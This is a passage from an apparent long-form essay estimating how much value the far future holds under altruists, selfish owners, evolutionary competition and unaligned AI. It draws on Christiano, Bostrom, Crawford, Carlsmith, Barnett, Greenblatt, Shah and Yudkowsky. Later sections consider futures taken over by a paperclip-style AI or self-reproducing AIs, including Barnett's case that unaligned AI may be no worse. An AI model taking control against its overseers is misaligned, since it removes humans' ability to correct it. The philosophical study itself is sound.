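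Christiano also thought self-interested people would have little reason to use resources sparingly for the sake of future generations. Someone trying to support as many good lives as possible would want to avoid wasting any energy, but the owner of a fifth of a galaxy has no need to be so careful unless they want something that takes nearly all of their share.

The remaining doubt was about what new minds would be like. People who create minds for their own purposes will make them useful, and Christiano saw no reason to expect useful minds to be happy. Almost all resources might support automation that feels nothing, or minds that crave survival but experience no joy, and self-interest would not lead such populations to make themselves happier. Without coordination to prevent it, this outcome could be ruled out only if something like a law of nature made productive people happy. Christiano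 found that implausible, but he knew several people who thought productive people were valuable whether or not they were happy, and the objection does not apply to their view.

### Altruists with 1% of the resources

Christiano expected altruists to account for most of the value of the future even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Let a be the altruists' share, eₐ their efficiency and eₛ the average efficiency of everyone else. If people use all reachable resources, the value of the future is

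V = a × eₐ + (1 − a) × eₛ,

and the altruists produce more than half of it when

eₛ / eₐ < a / (1 − a).

When a is 1%, the right-hand side is 1/99. If the altruists are fully efficient, everyone else's efficiency must be below about 1%. If the altruists are less efficient, the limit is lower still.

| Altruists' share of resources | Limit on everyone else's efficiency if altruists achieve 100% | Limit if altruists achieve 50% |
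|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

This claim is true only if altruism creates more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as self-interest. Christiano suspected that altruism creates "many times more value", but even fifty times as much would not be enough. Christiano argued that altruists should do at least as much good as anyone else, since they could otherwise copy whoever was doing more, but this only supports a minimum ratio of one. Christiano described this part of the case as mostly hand-waving.

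The claim also implies that a future with no altruists would have little value. If self-interested people are less than 1.01% efficient, a civilisation of only such people is worth at most about 0.01, the edge of the near-zero band, even if it uses every star. Someone who thinks self-interested people would reach 10% efficiency has to reject the claim, because altruists with 1% of the resources would then produce only about 9% of the total value.

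Whether the 1% limit is plausible depends on how people use their estates. Owners who live alone and leave their stars unused are about thirty orders of magnitude below it, while those who fill their estates with people living as well as they do could easily be above it.

### If people can recognise the best experiences

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a pair of views on which self-interest might lead to nearly the best outcome. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The second, which they call *meta-ethical hedonism*, is that goodness is a property of experiences to which we have direct access, so someone who has a good experience is more likely to believe it is good. Pain seems to work like this. It is hard to imagine being in agony and not thinking you are in pain, or thinking you are in agony and being wrong.

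If good experiences are equally transparent, very rich people could try an enormous range of experiences and keep the best. Because the goodness would lie in the experiences themselves, people with different tastes would eventually choose the same ones. An altruist who wanted the best for these people would choose the same experiences for them. A similar argument may work if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants.

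MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both views but are not confident in either. Elsewhere in the essay they give reasons to doubt that goodness is so easy to detect. Addicts can crave experiences they do not think are valuable, and in one experiment mice came to strongly desire painful stimuli. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem share no distinctive quality. If Parfit was right, there may be no single property for everyone to converge on.

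Even if both views are true, people can only sample experiences that are open to them. A bat cannot find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and the best experiences may be just as far beyond human beings. If so, people could create those experiences only for other kinds of minds, and self-interest gives them no reason to do that. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention two possible solutions. Personal identity may be loose enough that many kinds of people could become beings capable of the best experiences and still be themselves, or people may stop caring about identity after reflecting on it. In the second case, though, their motives would look much more impartial, so this would hardly be a success for self-interest. Some people may also refuse, perhaps reasonably, to become machines for producing bliss, even if bliss is all that makes a life go well.

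The argument also concerns only how good each life is, not how many lives there are. If a hundred billion people had all found perfect bliss, each would still own a fifth of a galaxy, and the argument gives them no reason to create new people who would share that bliss.

Other valuable things might arise because people need them to get what they want. Forethought lists knowledge, engineering, life and complex systems among the goods that may be valuable in themselves and are also useful for almost any plan. But someone who wants books only for the information in them will end up with far fewer than someone who loves owning books, and people who want knowledge only because it is useful will stop acquiring it when it stops being useful. Such incidental value could make the future very good but still far from the best feasible one.

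### Do selfish wants fill up?

Few people are entirely selfish, and there is an argument that a little concern for others may be enough if people are sufficiently rich. Forethought's 2026 paper states it with a *quasilinear* utility function,

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while g is roughly a straight line.

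Suppose that for some person f(x) is k ln x, g(y) is y, and k is $1 million a year. The last dollar they spend on themselves adds k/x and a dollar given away adds 1, so they keep the first million and give away everything above it. On an income of $100,000 they give nothing, and on $50 billion they give 99.998%. Someone who cares a thousand times less about others has a k of $1 billion and still gives away 98% of the $50 billion.

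Forethought considers this a good argument that most resources will go to whichever wants fill up most slowly. But those wants need not be altruistic. Suppose there is also something selfish, z, that never stops being worth having:

U = k ln x + c × z + y.

Once the person has met their ordinary needs, every further dollar goes to z if c is above 1 and to others if c is below 1. Even with c at 1.01, others get nothing, however rich the person becomes. A slight preference, whether selfish or generous, can therefore determine how a rich person spends everything beyond their ordinary needs.

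Forethought gives several examples of selfish wants that may never be satisfied. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to themselves that benefit nobody. Ideological wants, such as a desire for endless temples to a favoured god, can be just as insatiable.

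These wants would lead to very different levels of efficiency. By a hedonist's standards, the person who wants blissful copies might come quite close to the best use of resources without any altruism. They would run as many happy minds as their estate could support and save as much energy as they could. Their estate would fall short mainly if the best experiences required a different kind of mind, or if variety mattered. The galaxy collector achieves nothing of value unless untouched galaxies are valuable in themselves.

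A hundred billion Sun-like stars shining for ten billion years could power a single 38-watt mind at ordinary speed for about 10⁴⁶ years. A rich person who wanted only to go on living would leave nearly all that energy unused, unless they thought that running vast numbers of copies of themselves at once was a way of living longer.

Status works differently again. According to Forethought, a person's desire to be richer than as many people as possible levels off, and disappears once they are the richest of all. But if many people want to be the richest, only one can succeed, however many galaxies they acquire, and each gain by one gives the others a reason to acquire more. If the winner's satisfaction is the only valuable result, doubling the resources halves the value per unit.

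The satiation argument therefore shows that the most expansive wants of enormously rich people, even if weak today, may matter much more than the ordinary wants that take up most of their spending now, but it cannot show that these people will become altruists.

### What billionaires give

Billionaires appear to give away about 6% of their income, but they should be giving away most of it if selfish wants are satisfied first. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give away an estimated $50 billion a year. This estimate is based on giving by people with more than $30 million, who gave around $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would account for $40 billion to $50 billion if they gave in proportion. Across the population, how rich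 people are has very little correlation with the share they spend on charity, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation in Asterisk, Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that giving rates among the wealthy had stayed fairly flat, at 1% or 1.5% a year, through two earlier waves of concentrated wealth. If Reich meant a share of wealth, this is three to five times the rate implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers, and 20% to 30% of a 5% return.

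A flat rate at either level counts against the satiation argument, which predicts that the rate rises with wealth. People would be expected to give a constant share if their altruistic wants were satiated as fast as their selfish ones. With U = k ln x + m ln y, a person gives away the fraction m / (k + m) of their income at every level of wealth, so someone who gives 6% today would still give 6% if they owned a fifth of a galaxy.

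However, billionaires probably reinvest most of the other 94% rather than spending it on themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. They might eventually give the money they save to charity, or they might simply like being rich. Patient savers could also gain influence over time, whatever they intend to do with it.

Many billionaires have promised to give most of their money away when they die. A commenter on *Aligned AI is dual use technology* considers this weak evidence of altruism, since the dead have no selfish use for money, except perhaps in a trust fund for someone who is cryonically frozen. The promises still support part of the satiation argument, because they suggest that even a weak concern for others can determine how a fortune is spent once selfish uses have run out. But they do not show that wealth alone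 makes selfish uses run out. If people could live for billions of years, such promises might never take effect.

New fortunes from AI companies may be a better test. In the Asterisk conversation, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic might together have $400 billion in philanthropic assets. He thought they might spend around 10% of that a year. Reich warned that much of the money could sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for giving the money to charities.

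None of these figures measures how much people spend on optimising for the good. Philanthropy includes donations to opera houses and to religious causes that donors would support whatever the arguments against them. If 6% of income goes to charity, the share people give based on the best available reasons must be smaller.

### Minds created for other people's ends

Farming already creates enormous numbers of minds to serve human interests. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered for food in 2024. That was about 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

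The number of these animals that lived on factory farms is less certain, because there is no agreed definition and little good global data. The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 23 billion at any time, or nearly three per person (Our World in Data, *How many animals are factory-farmed?*, 2023). Factory farms probably account for a higher share of the animals killed each year, since most factory-farmed chickens live for less than two months and are replaced several times a year. World Animal Protection (2025) estimates that factory farms produced 76 billion animals in 2020. Fish farms may hold another 111 billion animals, but the number could be anywhere from 39 billion to 216 billion.

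Farmers wanted to produce meat cheaply and shoppers wanted to buy it, so both gained from the trade, as Smith would have expected. The chickens had no say, and they suffered even though nobody set out to harm them. Forethought points out that people have often overcome discrimination and cruelty by protesting, going on strike and building movements, none of which chickens can do. Future people could go further and design digital minds that never complained. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering caused by animal farming may well outweigh most or all of the improvement in human wellbeing so far.

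In a rich civilisation, servants could matter more than their owners in the same way. Suppose people use 10% of their resources for their own lives, at an efficiency of 1%, and 90% for minds that work for them. If those minds have an efficiency of −0.11%, they cancel out the good in their owners' lives. If they flourish and reach 10%, average efficiency rises to 9.1%, well above the near-zero band, even if the owners are no happier.

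Factory farming proves that trade among increasingly rich people can fail to give good lives to the minds they create, but it does not show how often this happens. People also breed dogs and cats for their own pleasure and usually treat them fairly well, partly because a happy pet is better company, whereas making chickens happy does little to make their meat cheaper or tastier. How future digital workers are treated may similarly depend on whether contented workers are more useful, unless people who care about them can bargain on their behalf.

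Farmed animals also seem to be an unusually bad case. The designers of a digital worker might be able to leave out the pain that evolution gave chickens. Keeping a whole animal alive is a wasteful way to make meat, and a technologically mature civilisation would probably find it cheaper to grow meat without one. Factory farming could then end even if people became no kinder. If machinery that felt nothing replaced the animals, the efficiency of the resources used would rise from below zero to zero.

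## Competitors and machines indifferent to value

The rich owners in the last section enjoyed their own lives. The reachable resources could instead go to whatever expands best, or to a machine whose goal has nothing to do with value. Minds and pleasures would then exist only where they were useful for something else. All the value in such a future would be incidental, so its efficiency would depend on how much good expanding, building and fighting produced.

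### Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a society of uploads, human minds that run on computers. An upload can copy itself as fast as it can pay for hardware, so natural selection could work much faster than it does among people. Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong, but he doesn't predict that either will happen.

In one scenario, uploads outsource parts of their thinking. Some firms sell better modules for arithmetic or planning, and uploads that keep using their own versions fall behind. Eventually the economy might consist of specialised modules that trade with each other and are together more capable than any human, but none of them would be conscious. In the other scenario, conscious minds may survive but stop having fun, because music, play and friendship take time, and workers who do without them earn more and make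 more copies of themselves.

Competition may not preserve these pleasures, even though evolution produced them. Bostrom argues that humour and art may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of intelligence or health. Future minds may have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them. The displays would then use resources without bringing any competitive benefit.

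How much enjoyment competition removes depends on how many resources the enjoyment takes and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two lineages start out equal, but one devotes part of its resources to enjoyment and grows more slowly by the same proportion. Expanding from one star system to 10²² takes about 73 doublings. The table gives the slower lineage's share of all resources once its rival has doubled 73 times.

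| Income spent on enjoyment | Final share of resources |
|---|---|
| 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | one part in 100 billion |

Pleasures that take few resources could therefore survive the settlement of space. But if the lineages kept taking each other's territory afterwards, even a 1% handicap would eventually eliminate any lineage that had it.

Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could ban the most ruthless strategies or tax them enough to remove their advantage. According to Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism*, Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form one. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds two other ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. Strong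 agreements among many powers might be enough, and so might a large advantage for defenders over attackers. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could prevent such a future without at least one of the three.

### Whether selection favours altruists

Christiano argued in the essay discussed earlier that competition among far-sighted agents rewards patience, not selfishness, so a lineage that values pleasure can postpone it until the competition is over. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Christiano expects that over a thousand years, preferences about one's own near future will die out and preferences about the long run will replace them.

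History has not gone this way, and Christiano thinks this is partly because people cannot reliably pass on their values. Parents cannot choose their children's values. A foundation that wants to last for centuries has to hire from the people available, whose values slowly replace the founder's. Minds that could design their successors would not have this problem.

Since selection of this kind neither favours nor penalises altruism, the value of the future depends on what far-sighted people want. Christiano guesses that a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. If his own values would lead to full efficiency, an outcome 10 times worse would be 10% efficient, well above the near-zero band, while one 1,000 times worse would be 0.1% efficient.

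Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that fanatics care about the long run too. Religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have all had a vision of how the whole world should be, and worked to bring it about. Crawford models the competition with the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

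where xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which that group's values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. A group gains ground as long as its values spread faster than average.

With only two groups, the model supports Christiano. "Aligned longtermists", who care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values, start at 1% of the population, and the other 99% care only about the near term. If the longtermists' values always spread 50% faster, they reach 10% of the population in about five years and 60% in about ten, taking a year as the unit of time. With a 10% advantage they need about 17 years to reach 5%. (Crawford's text gives seven, apparently a slip, since the equation yields only 2% by then.)

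Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2%. Their values spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the longtermists and 1 for everyone else. The equation gives these shares:

| Units of time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | almost none |

The longtermists' share of resources peaks at just over 20%, and then they lose nearly all of it to the fanatics. If the fanatics' favoured uses of resources are worthless, this civilisation's efficiency is at most 1.2% by the end of the table and still falling.

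Crawford considers it implausible that any group would keep its lead indefinitely, and an appendix to the paper shows why this matters. In its example, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. One of them always grows faster than the longtermists, whose rate stays at 1.5. But each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the longtermists can overtake them all.

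A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Fanatics may seize power ruthlessly, but longtermists may reason better and find it easier to cooperate. Crawford thinks longtermists would hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they worry about large-scale harm, unforeseen consequences and whether their own values are right. People who care only about the near term have fewer of these scruples and can still shape the distant future, as Crawford illustrates with Donald Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. The paper concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

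The model assumes, and Christiano denies, that some far-sighted values keep spreading faster than others. This is plausible for humans, because movements can recruit them through fear and the desire to belong. But nobody can recruit a mind that has fixed its own values and can pass them on exactly. If most minds became like that, each group might keep roughly the share it had when recruitment stopped. For Christiano to be right, fanatics would have to be fairly few at that point, but they would not have to recruit slowly forever.

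### Values that are a handicap

The claim that good agents can copy whatever their rivals do is now called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith argues that it may well be false in important ways, and that people often confuse this problem with the simpler one of negative-sum races, in which all the competitors lose. For example, settlers might burn enormous resources to reach new galaxies first, although they would all rather go slower. Since they all have a reason to agree on a speed limit, Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many such races.

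An agreement to slow down won't work with a rival that values the race itself. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An altruist can't offer them anything in return for slowing down, and one who copied them would have no resources left to create happy people.

A 1% advantage in speed could matter a great deal. Near the speed of light, it would let the locusts reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years before their rivals. If the altruists left ten million years earlier, they would be first only to galaxies within about a billion light years. The advantage would disappear if everyone could already travel so close to the speed of light that burning more fuel made no difference.

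Locusts that arrived second might also take over if they could drive out whoever was there. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space warfare favours defenders, and therefore estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This estimate assumes that everything is lost if warfare favours attackers and nothing is lost if it favours defenders. The commenter lists the race to launch probes as a separate danger, because it would disadvantage people who want to reflect before setting out.

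Agents with good values might also have more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, having to protect frail human bodies, or spending resources to keep their values from drifting. Carlsmith admits that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, because the assumption fails if any possible value system has an advantage, even one that actual competition might never produce. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require firm limits on competition, at least from locusts, even though whoever enforces those limits might become a tyrant or let civilisation stagnate.

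If future competitors are AIs, how selfish they become depends heavily on who selects them. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs as long as intelligent buyers choose the ones they want. Buyers may prefer obedient AIs, much as people bred dogs to be docile. The paper agrees that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

### What the winners would need

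A universe of locusts might still contain some value. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if they had intelligent rivals they would probably need to be highly intelligent themselves. Any mind that models itself and the world may be conscious, in which case the locusts would be too. Getting what one wants may also bring pleasure, though Carlsmith is more doubtful about this.

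The case for other goods is weaker. A gazelle is beautiful because evolution made it fast, but missiles are not especially beautiful and factories are only slightly more so. Cooperation benefits equals, but gives the strong no reason to be kind to the weak. Ongoing competition might still produce variety, with strategies that keep changing as they do in an ecosystem. Carlsmith compares the result to nature, which some people find wonderful and others dreadful.

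The worry is that if competition selects strongly for power alone, power and goodness will no longer go together. If they are correlated today, that may be because nobody has pursued power single-mindedly enough to break the correlation.

If all the value comes from working minds, a rough formula for efficiency is

e = w × c × q,

where w is the share of resources that runs minds, c is the share of those minds that are conscious, and q is how good their lives are per unit of resources, compared with the best use. Suppose half of all resources run minds and all the minds are conscious. If their lives are a tenth as good as the best use, efficiency is 5%. If their lives are a thousandth as good, it is 0.05%, and the future is near-zero. The earlier question of how far the best use outdoes ordinary good lives therefore matters here even if every locust is happy. Their lives might also be bad,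 since pain is one way to make a mind avoid damage, and e would then be negative.

### An AI with an unrelated goal

A single AI that had defeated all its rivals would have less need of minds. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would need workers to settle a galaxy, but would have little use for them once it had turned the matter into paperclips. If the work around each star took a million years and the star shone for ten billion, w could not exceed one part in 10,000 of the starlight, even if all the energy during that time went to conscious workers. An AI whose goal required endless calculation would keep far more minds running.

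Real AIs may want something less strange than paperclips. An AI is *aligned* if it shares the preferences of the people it works for. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that for a total utilitarian, a future with unaligned AIs may be worth about as much as one with aligned AIs. Barnett reasons that people mostly want good things for themselves and their families, so if aligned AIs serve those wants, most of the minds in the economy will exist because they are useful. Whether those minds are conscious will depend on whether conscious workers are cheaper, regardless of who is in charge.

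Barnett also thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. A machine that enjoyed making paperclips would be no stranger than a person who enjoys owning a luxury watch. Because developers train AIs largely on human writing, unaligned AIs may pick up human ideas about what is valuable, perhaps without attachments that a total utilitarian regrets, such as the wish to keep nature as it is. Barnett gives a probability of more than 30%, and possibly more than 40%, that alignment work makes the future worse by total utilitarian standards.

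Christiano had earlier warned against thinking of AIs as our children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says we could just as realistically imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Christiano distinguishes whether an AI has good experiences from whether it wants good things, and thinks the second matters far more in the long run. Even if an AI happened to want something that turned out to be conscious and happy, he would expect negligible value, because nobody would be optimising for it.

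Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could still have value. In 2018 he guessed that choosing carefully which unaligned AI to build could recover 25% of the expected value that building one would otherwise lose, though he said more thought might change the figure to zero or to above 90%. The gain would come mainly from finding an AI with worthwhile goals of its own, so the guess is little evidence about the value of by-products.

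Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, raised an objection similar to Christiano's in the comments on Barnett's post. Greenblatt expects the vast majority of value to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it. In Greenblatt's view, only a tiny fraction of computation will go into economic production, an even smaller fraction will run minds that matter morally, and those minds will have far less value per unit of computation than minds designed to have good lives. This makes w, c and q in the formula all small. If each were 1%, efficiency would be one in a million.

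Barnett replied that the motive behind an experience does not affect its value, so an AI that gives itself intense bliss for selfish reasons does as much good as one that gives the same bliss to another AI out of kindness. Barnett also withdrew any suggestion that workers' minds would be the main source of value, and put more weight on what AIs would consume for themselves. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create more beings, so there would be too few to make good use of the resources. Barnett agreed that this would be true of ten billion humans, but thought it counted in favour of unaligned AIs if they turned out to be more numerous. Greenblatt was not convinced that they would be, and thought current training was more likely to make AIs care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

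Greenblatt expects the future to be worth 5 to 20 times less if other humans control it than it would be under Greenblatt's own values, and 20 to 100 times less if unaligned AIs control it. Judged by Greenblatt's values, human control would achieve 5% to 20% of what was possible, and AI control 1% to 5%. Human control is therefore four times better on the optimistic figures and five times better on the pessimistic ones. Even the pessimistic figure for AI control is only on the edge of the near-zero band. But Greenblatt regards by-products as negligible, so nearly all of that 1% to 5% would have to come from AIs that deliberately create something good.

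### How much the by-products change the comparison

Rohin Shah, another participant in the same discussion, offered a simple model of why human control might be better. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's own. Shah's values would then have a weight of one in a thousand under human control, compared with an expected weight of one in a million under an AI with values drawn at random. From Shah's point of view, the human future is therefore a thousand times better.

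The model leaves out incidental value. Suppose resources used without regard to Shah's values still produce some good as a by-product, with an efficiency of b. The human future is then worth about 0.001 + b, and the AI future about 0.000001 + b.

| Efficiency of by-products (b) | Human future | AI future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 11 |
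| 1% | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The disagreement about who controls the future is therefore partly about b. In this model, it hardly matters whose values win if by-products reach 1% of the best efficiency, but almost everything depends on it if they reach only a millionth.

b could be very low because AIs may not need pleasure or pain. Shah points out that a brain has to learn and act at the same time, whereas current AI training separates the two. The training process adjusts the network according to a score, but the network never receives the score as an input, so it's unclear what it would feel as a reward. Shah gives perhaps a 20% probability that feeling evolved to deal with this kind of constraint and that AIs could do without it, but calls the number very made up. Taken alone, a 20% chance reduces the expected value of by-products by only a fifth. A bigger reduction would have to come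 from w or q.

### The reader and the collector

Even an AI that felt nothing would produce some things that people value. It would learn physics, build complex machines and find better ways to organise its work, because these help with almost any goal. But it would produce much less of them than someone who valued them for their own sake, since it would pursue them only as far as they served its other goals.

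A machine that values knowledge only as a means is like someone who buys books to read rather than to collect. A reader needs one copy of each book and may have no use for it after finishing it. A collector with twice as much money can buy twice as many books, but the extra money makes little difference to a reader who can already afford everything worth reading. Readers also have no interest in fine bindings, and will give up books altogether for a computer file with the same information, which a collector would not accept as a substitute. Similarly, the machine will replace understanding with a lookup table if that uses fewer resources, and will ignore every subject that has no practical use.

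A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a machine has R units of resources, spends K of them on knowledge and turns the rest into paperclips. Each unit spent on clips yields K / (K + 1), so knowledge makes a great difference at first, but productivity can never rise above 1. Total output is

(R − K) × K / (K + 1),

and it is highest when K = √(R + 1) − 1. With 10,000 units, the machine spends 99 on knowledge, or about 1%. With 10²² units, it spends about 100 billion, or one part in 100 billion. Someone who loved knowledge for its own sake and cared about nothing else would spend the lot. So the richer the machine is, the lower its efficiency by that person's standards, although the amount of knowledge keeps growing.

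The result depends on the assumption that useful knowledge is limited. If productivity instead kept rising as the tenth root of K, the machine would always spend one eleventh of its resources, or about 9%, on knowledge. The limits of physics make this unlikely for a machine alone in the universe. It is more plausible among rivals, because each has to keep learning as long as the others do. Permanent competition might then produce far more knowledge than an unopposed machine would, though much of it would be about winning wars.

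People with different values now agree that goods like health and wealth are worth having, because they are useful for many purposes. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as people get better at producing exactly what they want. A life designed to maximize pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who values satisfied desires would consider a poor use of resources. If even people who want good lives disagree this much, what is useful to a machine indifferent to value is unlikely to be close to the best on any of their views.

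### Views on which by-products are worth a great deal

Some views rate these futures much more highly. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett sees value in satisfying an AI's preferences for their own sake, however much one disagrees with them. Someone who wants only that existing agents get what they want might be content with a universe of paperclips, since its only inhabitant has what it wants. As Carlsmith points out, the same person would have to be just as content when sadists got what they wanted.

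A total utilitarian about preferences would still be disappointed, because creating new agents with satisfied preferences also adds value on that view. The best use of resources would be to run as many agents as possible with strong, easily satisfied preferences. The machine makes agents only when it needs workers, so it would produce less of this value than its resources allow.

Knowledge may be different, because a second copy of a discovery is arguably worth much less than the first. If the value lies in someone understanding the laws of nature, a machine could achieve nearly all of it with a tiny fraction of its resources. It would still leave out history, literature and any mathematics that did not help it make paperclips. People who value complexity might also be satisfied with a universe full of intricate factories, unless they think forests have a kind of complexity that factories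 lack.

One can also value growth and power for themselves, and on that view locusts would be highly efficient. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came close to this view by treating evolution as the progress of the universe towards God. Carlsmith mentions such views but does not share them.

By-products could also be enough on a bounded view with a low ceiling. If an indifferent machine's by-products were only one hundred-billionth as good as the best use of its resources, they would still be worth as much as 100 billion excellent star systems. With the ceiling used earlier, that is practically the maximum value, unless bads count separately from goods and the workers suffer.

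## A goal close to the good but not the same

A civilisation can also waste most of its resources while trying hard to do good. This could happen if people arranged whole galaxies to fit an account of value that they sincerely believed but that was slightly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two such futures. One is full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow, while in the other, people live rich lives of striving, understanding, friendship and art. If a good life takes more than pleasant experiences, the first future may lose almost everything of value. If experience is all that matters, the second wastes resources that could have run happiness machines.

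The second mistake, creating rich lives when only pleasure matters, is less likely to lose all the value. Rich lives contain a good deal of pleasure, so a hedonist would give them some value. They might reach a tenth of the best efficiency or only a ten-thousandth, depending on how much more efficiently hedonium produces pleasure than ordinary good lives do. Happiness machines have no friendships and understand nothing, so someone who thinks friendship and understanding are essential could value a universe of such machines at zero, however intense the bliss.

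### Why theories that agree today come apart

Hedonists would cure a sick child. So would people who think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, and people who hold an *objective list* theory, on which goods like knowledge and friendship also make a life better. Health is useful on all three theories. Forethought compares moral views to lists of improvements in order of priority. Many lists start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but eventually they have no more items in common. After that point, pursuing the best outcome on one view rules out the best outcome on another.

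A footnote in MacAskill's series suggests why the early items match. Philosophers test theories of wellbeing against intuitions about practical cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform, so the theories that pass agree about such cases. But many different theories can agree about those few cases and disagree widely about all others.

Today's agreement may also result partly from social pressure. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who start at the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

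Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* applies a similar idea to happiness, which he calls an amalgam of correlated things, such as how much positive emotion people feel and how meaningful they find their lives (quoted in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*). When two measures are strongly but imperfectly correlated, whoever scores highest on one rarely scores highest on the other. A civilisation that sought the life with the most positive emotion would therefore probably miss the most meaningful one.

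How much it would lose depends on how value is distributed. Suppose we choose whichever of a million options scores highest on a measure that is imperfectly correlated with true value, and both follow bell curves. That option will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the measure. Its expected true value is that figure times the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 we can expect to get 90% of the best option's advantage over the average. If value is heavy-tailed, the loss is much greater. The last column assumes that the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier lognormal example.

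| Correlation between the measure and true value | Advantage kept if value follows a bell curve | Typical share of the best value if its logarithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% |

Pursuing a goal close to the good achieves nearly as much value as pursuing the good itself only if the best options are not much better than the rest. The evidence on whether they are much better was inconclusive for pleasure and even weaker for other goods.

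*Contra Scott Alexander* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict everywhere, not only at the extremes, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity. Both claims could be true of different comparisons. The two may rise together across a population, because illness and poverty damage both. But someone who already has health, money and time may have to choose between a pleasant year and a meaningful one. Nearly everyone in a technologically mature civilisation would be in that position.

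Some views about what is good differ more than any two correlated measures do. A person who thinks the best life is one of worship may consider a universe of mindless bliss an abomination rather than second-best. But people who care mainly about preventing suffering need not worry much about a goal that is slightly wrong, because a civilisation can pursue most goals without creating much suffering.

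### Yudkowsky's claim and Grace's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known statement of the worry in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morals, including the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but thinks such a galaxy would exist only if the goals that shaped it had come from human morals in this way.

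Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the third mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

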